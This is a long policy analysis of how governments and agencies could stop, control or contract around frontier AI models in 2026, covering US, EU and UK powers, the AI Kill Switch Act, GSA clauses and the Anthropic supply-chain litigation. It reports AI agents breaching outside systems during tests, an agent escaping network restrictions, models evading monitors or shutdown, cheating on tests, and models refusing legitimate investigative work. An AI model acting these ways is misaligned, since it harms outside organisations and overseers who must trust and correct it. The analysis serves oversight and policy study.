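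The Justice Department may bring more such cases now that it has a task force, announced on 5 November 2026, to coordinate its criminal and civil enforcement on AI. The task force's functions include setting priorities and keeping investigations from interfering with each other, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. It does not give prosecutors any new power to stop a model.

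### What the Super Intelligence Force can order

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* noted that Trump had not explained what powers the force would have. Nothing in the force's reported charter allows it to give orders to a developer.

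The Force has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on AI risks and recommend what the government should do. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the charter proposes examining whether AI companies should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches. The Force's demand for immediate disclosure implied that it believes it can already require this, so it is odd that the charter treats the question as open.

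At its first meeting, in mid-October, it asked the president's council of science advisers to study three kinds of risk, including "model control and accountability", according to *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), a report in the conservative outlet RedState. Clayton said the meeting also set out how to make sure companies carried out the voluntary White House Accord.

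Some members of the Force have powers in their other jobs. For example, Andrew Ferguson can open an FTC case. Scott Kupor, a vice chair who runs the government's personnel office, has suggested that private auditors report to company boards while officials could still verify compliance and pursue enforcement, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. For now, enforcement would have to come from an agency with its own legal authority. Representative Lori Trahan complained that the Force lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress.

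In practice, a developer might still do what Clayton asked. Anthropic turned down an informal request in June and got a formal order.

### Europe and Britain

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the express power that US agencies lack. Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, it can ask the developer of a general-purpose model to comply with its legal duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Withdrawing a hosted model would mean no longer offering it to new customers, and recalling it would also mean disabling it for existing ones. Although this is formally a "request", a developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of turnover, the same maximum as for withholding documents.

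The Commission can start with a formal dialogue and make any promises the developer offers binding. It can demand measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised serious, well-supported concern about a risk on a European scale. This requirement protects developers from hasty decisions based on a rival's complaint, but it could also slow the response, and the Act sets no emergency timetable for these measures.

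A European Commission order would apply only to the European market. If the danger came from what the model was doing on servers in the United States, withdrawing the model from sale in Europe would not remove that danger. A model used only inside the company that developed it might fall outside the Commission's powers. The Commission does not appear to have restricted, withdrawn or recalled a frontier model, or fined a developer, under these rules so far.

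However, a European regulator has used an older law to take a chatbot offline. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, then restored it about four weeks later after changing its privacy information and age checks. OpenAI could comply by blocking access only in Italy, so the order was much more precise than the Fable 5 letter. But a data protection order would fit poorly if an agent were attacking companies without processing any personal data.

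Britain has no statute for frontier AI, and UK AISI cannot order a developer to do anything. The government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for one, along with a single regulator.

The Civil Contingencies Act 2004, a general emergency law, lets British ministers make temporary regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case. Ministers might use them to block a model in Britain during a catastrophe, but for anything smaller they would have to ask the company. To stop the model worldwide, they would have to persuade an American developer or the American government.

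### When companies stop by themselves

Most of the known stoppages of 2026 were the companies' own decisions, and they affected parts of the business that no government order has. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some of the reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for completing tasks) meant to prepare its latest models for release. The pause lasted two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

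On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. On 31 August, it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted cyber evaluations run with outside partners and paused riskier training environments for several weeks.

On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got around its network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The company stopped the run. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models if the work involved tools, defined broadly. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to the summer's incidents on government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident it had added enough safeguards.

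About a week later, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its permissions. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead.

These decisions are good evidence that developers will sometimes give up time and money for safety. They could also be far more precise than an outside order, since OpenAI's staff could stop a single training run or type of tool use. No US agency had clear power to order any of these pauses, and an agency would have struggled even to learn that a training run needed stopping.

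The same companies also decided when to resume, and nobody outside could check whether they were ready. OpenAI had misjudged this in the summer, when it resumed its cyber tests the day before agents got onto the internet. Competitive pressure makes such mistakes more likely.

A voluntary pause also depends on the company agreeing that there is a problem. In June, Anthropic disagreed with the government about Fable 5. The company may have been right, but a government facing a real emergency would need some way to overrule the developer.

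### A purpose-built emergency power

The leading proposal in Congress is the AI Kill Switch Act. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack. The bill would require large developers to build and maintain the means to restrict or shut down their own models, and to do so when the secretary of homeland security ordered it, according to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*.

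The secretary could issue such an order if a model sabotaged an instruction to shut down, hid its actions from monitors, or gained unauthorised access to its own weights. Unintended behaviour that caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage would also qualify. The order would have to be proportionate, so the secretary might start by ordering the company to cut off some users, reduce the model's computing power or disable one capability. The company would have to preserve the weights and records, which would help investigators.

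The developer could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and could later go to a federal appeals court. In the meantime, it would have to obey or face a fine of up to $20 million a day. For a company with an annual turnover of $20 billion, 30 days of fines at that maximum would equal the EU's maximum fine of 3 percent of turnover.

Rasser, who works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy organisation, wants Congress to create an independent review agency as well as the emergency power. After a credible report of an acute threat, the agency would have 72 hours to check it and could then impose a temporary order. The order would lapse unless the agency put its reasons in a written decision within 30 days. A narrow jailbreak might call for a patch and closer monitoring, with emergency orders reserved for acute threats. He argues that the agency could work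 this quickly because it would have tested the model before release.

His best argument is that the government already stops models but does it badly. In June it relied on a private warning from one company, a secret letter and a statute meant for something else. A law written for this purpose would at least specify what officials must prove and how long an order can last. Days before the letter, Amodei, whose company had the most to lose, had called for a government power to block models that outside assessors found unacceptably risky. He also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

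The requirement to build controls in advance may be more valuable than the power to give orders. If Anthropic had been able to disable the disputed capability or limit access reliably, the government could have asked for something narrower than it got. The same controls would also help developers in their own emergencies.

Critics worry first that officials will be wrong. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that every AI model, like all other software, has vulnerabilities that need patching, and asks whether the government can switch a model off whenever somebody reports one. There are so few frontier developers that a company reporting a flaw may well be a competitor of the model's developer. An independent check within 72 hours would reduce this danger, but if officials acted before the check was finished, the model could be offline for three days.

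Officials could also abuse the power. The Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk three months before the Fable 5 order. Its secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order as further proof he had been right to break with the company. The government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable cyber capabilities. This does not prove that the order was retaliation, and Rasser's argument does not depend on whether it was. But a president could use an emergency power to punish a company he disliked, and under the Kill Switch Act the company would have to shut down its model before any judge saw the evidence.

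Suspensions also hurt people who have done nothing wrong. Legion told the court that losing access to Anthropic's models was eroding its viability as a business. CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic relations, argues that the June shutdown hurt the cyber defenders who had been using the models, angered Europeans and helped Chinese competitors. If more hospitals, banks and agencies came to rely on the same model, each suspension would hurt more customers. Rolling back to an earlier version would spare most of them, which is a good reason to require developers to keep one ready.

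Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute doubts that the power would work even if officials used it well. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he says it is "very unlikely" that officials could use the bill to resolve a cyber intrusion immediately. He also fears a "false baseline of safety", in which companies do only what the law requires. That fear is speculative, but the events of 2026 support his doubt about a quick response. OpenAI found out about its agents' attack on Hugging Face a week after it ended, and about the Medicare breach after eight weeks, so an order to stop would have come too late in both cases.

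As introduced, Rep. Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill would not have applied to the Hugging Face attack, the Medicare breach or the visa applications. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers systems offered to outside users and excludes incidents during structured testing. All three incidents began in tests, and the first two involved unreleased models. The bill also applies only if the company earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. If regulators applied that threshold to each model separately, a newly launched model such as Fable 5 might not qualify until its developer was about to replace it.

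On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wanted it passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January. Legislators could make the bill more useful by removing its exclusion for tests, but companies might then run fewer tests if a bad result could lead to an emergency order. Developers rely on those tests partly to find out how their models misbehave. A narrower rule could keep the exclusion for misbehaviour that stays inside the test and allow an order once an agent has reached someone else's systems.

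## What can an agency secure through its own contracts?

Before signing a contract for a frontier model, an agency can ask for logs, warnings and the right to end the contract, without waiting for Congress. But the company it signs with often neither trained the model nor runs it.

### How agencies buy frontier AI

Some US agencies contract directly with a developer, as the Department of War did in July 2025. Others use a model through a cloud company such as Microsoft or Amazon, or buy a product from a contractor that has built another company's model into it. Resellers often handle the sale.

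The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, negotiates contracts that other agencies can use. In August 2025 it added OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude to its catalogue of these contracts, the Multiple Award Schedule. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use*, developers had been selling through Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds while they waited for approval from FedRAMP, the federal programme that vets the security of cloud services.

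At first, OpenAI and Anthropic offered their products government-wide for $1, and Google charged 47 cents per agency. MeriTalk (2026) reported that in late October 2026, GSA and Anthropic replaced introductory per-user prices with charges for actual use, at a 40 percent discount. GSA also made a deal with US AI, a small business. Agencies can try its platform in $1 pilot projects until September 2028.

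A purchase can involve a chain of companies. Suppose an agency orders a claims-handling tool from a reseller. An integrator built the tool, a cloud company hosts the model inside it, and a fourth company trained the model. The agency has a contract only with the reseller.

The developer's commercial terms pass down this chain with the product. Such terms commonly let a developer update or retire a model, enforce its usage policy, limit its liability and delete request logs after a set period. If the cloud company doesn't owe the integrator logs, the integrator can't pass them on to the reseller, nor the reseller to the agency. The reseller might promise them anyway, and the agency could then claim damages for the broken promise, but damages wouldn't give it the logs it needs during an incident.

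### The federal rules

The White House's Office of Management and Budget set the general policy in two memoranda on 3 April 2025. M-25-21 covers the use of AI and sets its strictest rules for "high-impact" systems, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights, safety or access to services. Agencies must test these systems before use, monitor them afterwards, provide human oversight and give people a way to appeal. M-25-22 covers purchases and tells agencies to include contract terms on data rights, continued testing and avoiding dependence on one supplier.

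The office added a third memorandum, M-26-04, in December 2025 to carry out President Trump's order against "woke AI". It tells agencies to obtain documents, including the usage policy and a summary of how the model works, from suppliers of large language models (LLMs). None of the three memoranda gives suppliers a fixed number of hours to report an incident.

The General Services Administration (GSA) published a first draft of its new AI contract clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, in March 2026, revised it in June and issued the final text on 28 September. The clause took effect on 19 October as a "class deviation", which lets GSA change its purchasing rules immediately and go through formal rulemaking later. It applies to new GSA solicitations, and contracting officers may add it to existing contracts, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. GSA was scheduled to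 add it to the Multiple Award Schedule on 6 November, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

The clause covers purchases in which an LLM is a material feature and handles government data. It generally leaves out AI that a contractor uses only in its own back office. An agency that buys outside GSA would have to write its own terms or adopt these.

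The table compares the clause's deadlines with those in two sets of cybersecurity rules. The clause's deadlines are taken from Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) and FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Evidence preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSA clause | Incident affecting government data in an LLM | 72 hours after discovery, then daily updates until resolved | 90 days |
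| GSA clause | Material violation of the clause | 72 hours after the contractor actually knows of it | – |
| GSA clause | Material change, such as adding or replacing a model | 30 calendar days in advance | – |
| GSA clause | Material change that materially worsens performance, truthfulness, bias or safeguards | 7 calendar days | – |
| GSA clause | Developer retires a model | 5 business days after the developer's notice | – |
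| Defence clause (DFARS 252.204-7012) | Cyber incident affecting protected defence information or the systems that hold it | 72 hours after discovery | At least 90 days after the report |
| FedRAMP procedures | Security incident in an approved cloud service | 1 hour after identification, then daily updates | Depends on the service's logging requirements |

The defence clause also lets the Department of War ask for information and equipment it needs for forensic analysis. The Department of War (2026) was still correcting errors in its information security clauses in July, so officials should check the clause's number and wording in their own contracts.

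GSA has tried to deal with long supply chains through "flowdown", which requires a contractor to put certain duties into its subcontracts. The June draft applied to the whole chain, including developers and hosts that might have no part in the government's contract (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*). BSA, a software trade association, objected that contractors had no way to make requirements "flow up" to developers. PSC (2026), which represents government contractors, called the duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models. These developers may not know who has downloaded their models.

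The final clause requires the contractor to pass duties down only to subcontractors that handle government data. This follows a principle that an Nvidia executive had urged on GSA: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." The limit is sensible for protecting data, but it leaves a gap when an agency needs to investigate an incident. If a cloud company runs the model on its own servers and the developer never sees the agency's data, the clause may not require the contractor to pass any duties to the developer, even though only the developer knows how it trained the model.

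### Terms for finding out what happened

Early notice of an incident lets an agency save evidence and warn the people affected. Suppliers object to filing duplicate reports and to reporting events that did not affect the customer. GSA conceded both points in its final clause, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). The clause covers only incidents that may affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of government data. A contractor with a FedRAMP-approved system can reuse a report it has already filed under federal cybersecurity rules, if the report contains substantially the same information and reaches the contracting officer at the same time.

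But "confidentiality, integrity or availability" is a cybersecurity definition. If a model starts giving more wrong answers, nobody has stolen, altered or blocked any data, so a supplier could argue that there is nothing to report. An agency that wants such failures reported should also define an incident by the model's error rate.

Logs let an agency reconstruct what a system did. When a system works in several steps, such as searching documents before it answers, the GSA clause requires the supplier to provide an audit trail and a summary of the recorded steps. The supplier does not have to explain the model's internal reasoning. The government owns the model's outputs, but the clause's final text excludes metadata and logs from the definition of outputs. Suppliers have reasons to withhold fuller logs, because these logs can reveal how a product works and cost money to store.

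An agency can also reduce the logs available after an incident by asking the developer to keep no record of its requests, as some customers do to protect confidential information. An agency that does this should keep its own complete record, because nobody else will have one.

The 90-day preservation period is short for a serious investigation. The Cyber Safety Review Board took about eight months to report on the Microsoft breach. An agency could ask the contractor to keep the evidence until the agency no longer needs it, though the contractor would probably want to be paid for storage.

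An audit right lets the agency check a supplier's claims. GSA reserves the right to run automated assessments of a model for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else the government chooses. An agency can use this right to test the model, but questioning the model won't show whether the developer skipped a safety check. Suppliers worry about trade secrets and vague standards. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, shares the second worry and told Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, that she did not know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" means.

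European public buyers can also use voluntary model clauses for buying AI, which a public-procurement community supported by the European Commission updated in March 2025. The full version follows the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include systems for judging who is eligible for public benefits. It requires the supplier to build in automatic logging, cooperate with audits, correct a system that no longer meets the requirements, and help the buyer explain how the system contributed to a decision about a particular person.

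The European duty to explain would help someone appealing a refused benefit more than GSA's summary of recorded steps would, but GSA's clause has more useful deadlines. The European clauses omit matters such as liability and payment, so a buyer has to attach them to a fuller contract.

Logs and audits don't replace an engineer who knows the model. An agency can require the supplier to make such engineers available within a day and to get the same promise from the developer. Suppliers resist because their best engineers are expensive and busy, and because anything the engineers admit could help someone sue. The agency can't guarantee that what the engineers say will stay out of court.

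### Terms for controlling the version

A fixed-version clause keeps the same model in place until the agency agrees to change it. Developers already sell dated versions through their APIs, so this is not an unusual request. The contract should also fix the filters, standing instructions and document search around the model, because the system may answer differently if the supplier changes these, even when the model stays the same.

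Every old version a supplier keeps running ties up hardware that could run a newer one. Suppliers also don't want to be responsible for a version with known security flaws because a customer refused to update. A workable clause would let the supplier make emergency security fixes and require it to tell the agency at once.

Advance notice gives the agency time to test a change. The GSA clause requires 30 days' notice of a material change, though it has separate rules for emergencies. A supplier that updates its product every few weeks may find 30 days very long, especially if other customers are waiting for the improvement. Contractors that use another company's model may not know about a change in time to give notice. Legal 500 points out that they may depend on the model's provider for this information.

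A rollback clause would let an agency return to the previous model after a bad update instead of waiting for a fix. GSA's March draft provided for access to old and new models at the same time, according to Mondaq's *AI For Government* (2026). The final clause instead requires the contractor to make best efforts to provide a successor when a model is retired. That helps an agency that is losing its model, but not one whose new model is faulty. An agency should therefore specify in its own order how long the supplier must keep the previous version ready and how quickly the supplier must restore it.

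### Terms for stopping and leaving

Under the GSA clause, the government can suspend its use of a model at any time. The June draft had allowed suspension only "until performance issues are satisfactorily addressed". Suppliers dislike losing revenue when nobody has shown that they did anything wrong.

An exit clause lets the agency move to another supplier. GSA's clause requires contractors to help export government data in standard formats and bars restrictions that would seriously hinder a move. When a contract ends, the contractor must delete the government's data, including backups and any model weights it adjusted specifically for the government, unless the contracting officer directs otherwise in writing. An agency that leaves a supplier because of an incident should first have the contracting officer tell the contractor in writing to keep this material. Otherwise the contractor could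 destroy evidence by doing what the contract requires.

Suppliers resist exit terms because these terms make it easier for customers to leave, and because deleting every copy of something from backups is difficult. They did win a cap on what they owe towards decommissioning if the government terminates an order for cause, set at 25 percent of that order's value.

### A faulty update to a benefits system

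A hypothetical agency uses a hosted model to sort 40,000 benefit claims a day. The model sends straightforward claims for quick payment and the rest to staff for review. It puts 2 percent of claims, or 800 a day, in the wrong group. Then an unannounced update raises the error rate to 5 percent, or 2,000 a day. If the agency discovers the problem after nine days, the update will have caused 10,800 extra errors, compared with 1,200 if the agency discovers it after one day.

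The 72-hour incident rule probably does not help, because there has been no security breach. The 30-day rule helps only if the update counts as a material change. A contractor that replaced one model with another would have to give notice, but one whose supplier adjusted the existing model might call that a routine update.

GSA's seven-day rule fits better, because the update made the model perform worse. But if the seven days run from the update and the contractor uses all of them, the model will already have made 8,400 extra errors. The contractor also has to know that performance has fallen, and it may not, because neither it nor the developer necessarily knows the right answer for each claim.

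The agency is in a better position to notice. It could keep 1,000 old claims with known correct answers and run them through the model every night. At an error rate of 2 percent, it would expect about 20 mistakes, and chance alone would rarely produce more than 30. At 5 percent, it would expect about 50. The test would add 2.5 percent to the model's workload and almost certainly catch the update within a day. The benefits system would probably count as high-impact under M-25-21, so the agency would have to monitor it anyway.

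| Terms in the contract | When the agency finds out | Extra errors |
|---|---|---|
| None that apply | After nine days, from its own staff or complaints | 10,800 |
| Notice of a harmful change within seven days | By the seventh day, if the contractor has noticed | Up to 8,400 |
| Right to test the model every night | After one day | 1,200 |
| Fixed version, with a test before any change | Before the update takes effect | None |

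Once the agency knows about the problem, it can stop using the model immediately, but it then needs another way to sort 40,000 claims a day. If the suspension lasts five days and staff can't take over the sorting, 200,000 claims pile up. For many claimants, a long delay could be worse than a 5 percent chance of going into the wrong group, so an agency with no rollback clause might reasonably decide to keep using a model it knows is faulty. With a rollback clause, it could restore the old version the day it learned of the problem.

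The agency still has to find the mistakes. In nine days the model has sorted 360,000 claims, about 18,000 of them wrongly. If the logs record which version handled each claim, the agency knows which claims to check. If it still has the old version, it can also run all 360,000 through that version and compare the results. Because the model sorts claims into only two groups, the two versions would disagree on between 10,800 and 25,200 claims, depending on how much their mistakes overlap, and staff could check those first. The comparison would miss any claim that both versions got wrong, but the update did not cause those mistakes.

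Nothing so far explains why the update made the model worse. The agency needs the developer's help to find out, and it may have no right to that help if it bought the tool from a reseller.

### Can the government insist on its terms?

There are only a few leading developers, so an agency that can't get these terms from one may not get them from another. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), an association of government suppliers, warned GSA that burdensome requirements could drive companies out of the market and leave the government "less, not more, secure". Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule, as Will reported.

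The changes between March and September suggest that such pressure works. GSA dropped a ban on AI components from outside the United States. It also dropped a broad licence to use contractors' systems "for any lawful Government purpose", a phrase much like the one at the centre of a dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War. It narrowed the incident reporting requirement and no longer claimed ownership of logs.

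Not every concession was a defeat for the government, however. A ban on foreign components would have been hard to comply with, and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group that sells nothing to the government, also considered the final version a significant improvement. GSA also kept a provision that worried suppliers a great deal, under which its clause overrides the contractor's commercial terms wherever the two conflict.

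The government has considerable bargaining power when its agencies buy together. Companies that offer a product for $1 evidently want the customer for reasons other than immediate revenue, such as the prestige of federal use or the chance of larger sales later. GSA can also penalize refusal. When it adds a clause to the Multiple Award Schedule, contractors have 60 days to accept, according to Mondaq's *The GSA AI Clause Clock Is About To Start* (2026). GSA rarely grants exceptions and can decline to extend the contracts of companies that don't accept. A small agency negotiating alone could not make a comparable threat.

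The nominal prices weaken an agency's leverage, though, because customers usually respond to bad service by withholding payment, and withholding $1 has no effect. GSA's 25 percent cap would limit the contractor's share of the decommissioning costs on a $1 order to 25 cents. Charging by use, as Anthropic now does, gives agencies more leverage because the supplier loses revenue whenever an agency suspends the model.

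The government's position is weakest when the developer isn't a party to the contract. GSA can threaten a reseller with the loss of its schedule contract, but the reseller can't make a developer keep an old version running. GSA would do better to negotiate rollback, access to logs and help from engineers directly with developers in its government-wide deals. It should also require that the same terms apply when agencies buy through a reseller or a cloud company.

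### Incidents outside the contract

A contract covers only the systems an agency buys, however good its terms. Services Australia had not bought the model behind the Medicare breach, so an ordinary purchase contract would have given it no right to be told about the breach.

Even if GSA's incident rule had been in force, its 72-hour deadline would also not have applied to the visa applications that Anthropic's model filed during a test. Federal agencies could buy Claude through GSA, but the rule covers only an LLM "used in the performance of the contract".

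The government could use its contracts to require every developer it buys from to report any unauthorised contact between the developer's agents and a government system, including during tests. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would have a strong reason to accept if they wanted to keep their federal customers. But the term would not bind a foreign developer with no US government contracts, someone running their own copy of an open-weight model, or an American developer that decided federal business was not worth the conditions.

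## What happens when a supplier refuses the government's terms?

When an agency and a supplier can't agree on terms, they usually do business with someone else. In early 2026, however, after Anthropic refused a term that the Department of War wanted in its AI contracts, the department declared the company a supply chain risk under two statutes. One federal court has since struck down the first designation, and another has upheld the second.

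### From contract to designation

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the defence department used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms from March 2025. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

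Anthropic's usage policy for the department was looser than its policy for ordinary customers. For example, it allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. But it ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision. Anthropic could not technically enforce these two exclusions or see how the department used the model, so it relied on the department to honor them.

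In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department platform. The department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, told officials to put "any lawful use" language in every department contract for AI services.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to exclude autonomous weapons because he thought Claude was not reliable enough for them, given the harm a mistake could do. He objected to surveillance partly because AI made possible kinds that legislators had not foreseen, and a promise to stay within the law would not rule those out. For three months, he exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the department.

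On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei until 5pm on 27 February to accept the term. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, saying the company could not "in good conscience" agree.

About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal determinations on 3 March. On 5 March the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems.

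The negotiations had not actually ended. On 4 March, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two statutes, two courts

Both statutes let an agency exclude a supplier without the usual procedure for barring a contractor. They differ mainly in whose conduct counts as a risk.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 law on threats to sensitive defence systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
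| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the person may do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | Sabotage a product, add unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise manipulate it |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Designation unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Designation upheld by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |

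Hickey explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (2026) that a supplier excluded under the 2018 law can take its challenge to the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic therefore had to bring two cases, and it filed both on 9 March.

The courts disagreed from the start. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the first designation, Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the second designation. It weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the military obtained AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

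### Why Lin ruled for Anthropic

Lin's final ruling, on 27 August, rested partly on the word "adversary". She read section 3252 as a law against covert sabotage, and Anthropic had stated its objections openly. The department's lawyers argued that a company this hostile might turn to sabotage if it didn't get its way, but Lin found no evidence for that.

She also found that the department had skipped safeguards that Congress put in the law. The secretary must explain to congressional committees which milder measures he considered and why they would not work. In his letters, Hegseth said none were available but did not discuss any. The department's regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote the four-page assessment instead, while he was still negotiating the contract.

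Finally, Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for speaking publicly. Michael had written that the risk grew when Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press, and Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" in his announcement. Lin also concluded that the government had violated Anthropic's right to due process by denying it a chance to respond before acting.

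None of this obliged the department to buy Claude. Lin wrote that it was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

### Why the D.C. Circuit ruled for the department

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's opinion. According to a law firm's summary published by Mondaq, the majority held that section 4713 does not require a supplier to have hostile intent. The way Anthropic trained Claude could limit the department's use of it, even if the company could not change the model afterwards.

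Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes two incidents that the court considered. Claude had turned down questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had claimed that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The Department of War feared that a model might refuse to cooperate during an operation and that people could die as a result. The court's majority found this fear reasonable.

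Lin had considered what appear to be the same two incidents and given them little weight. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and the record contained no evidence that the CDC was dissatisfied. In the other incident, an Anthropic executive talking to a software supplier had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Amodei later told the department that Anthropic had no objection.

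Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought section 4713 required the same malicious intent as the older law and that the department had therefore used it unlawfully. At the hearing in May she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

The statute's wording gives both readings some support. In 2018 Congress wrote "any person" where it had earlier written "an adversary", which favours the majority. But "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes sabotaging products and extracting data, which people do on purpose, so it could easily mean other deliberate acts. Training a model to refuse certain requests is also deliberate, but developers usually do it to prevent harm rather than to obstruct a customer.

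The different wording explains only part of the split, because the courts also disagreed about why the government acted. The D.C. Circuit concluded that the government excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its public advocacy. Hegseth's ultimatum supports this view, since he threatened the designation unless Anthropic accepted the term. But Michael's memo is hard to explain if publicity played no part. The contract dispute also doesn't explain why Hegseth tried to stop military contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic, a ban that the government's own lawyers conceded had no legal basis.

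The D.C. Circuit also excused the department's failure to give Anthropic the advance notice that section 4713 requires, finding the error harmless. Lin had treated a similar failure as a serious violation.

For now, Lin's permanent injunction blocks the first designation and the wider bans, while the department may use the second designation to keep Anthropic out of its own contracts. Mondaq advises contractors that they need to remove Claude only if a contracting officer tells them to in writing, and that they can generally keep using it for unrelated work. According to Steptoe, the department had not posted the formal exclusion order it would need to apply the ban broadly by 19 October. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November.

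### Who could switch Claude off?

The department originally argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a war, as Michael warned in his March memo. On 17 March he told the California court that this was "reasonably likely". A week later he dropped the claim and wrote only about the risk from updates. The government's lawyers eventually said that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern".

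Anthropic had submitted evidence that it could not do this, and the government did not rebut it. Once Anthropic delivers a model to the department or its main contractor, it cannot read the department's requests, alter the model or shut it down. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores requests for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the department and its cloud providers test before installing it.

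In an incident, the department would therefore have the logs and the power to switch Claude off, and Anthropic would know only what officials chose to tell it. If the company discovered a dangerous fault in Claude while working for another customer, it could warn the department but could not switch off the department's copy.

The government's remaining argument was that Anthropic might "poison" an update without the department noticing. At a July hearing, its lawyers described AI models as "staggeringly enormous and opaque", according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). The concern is reasonable because UK AISI has found that models cheat on tests and do not reliably admit it, so a model could pass the department's tests and still misbehave later.

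But the concern applies to every frontier developer, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The department also decides when to install an update, so if it distrusts a new version, it can keep the old one while it runs more tests.

### A model that refuses in an emergency

For incident response, the D.C. Circuit's point about training matters more than the fear of sabotage. Even a well-meaning developer can train a model to be cautious in ways that make it fail during an emergency. Hugging Face had this problem in July, when proprietary models refused to help it investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents.

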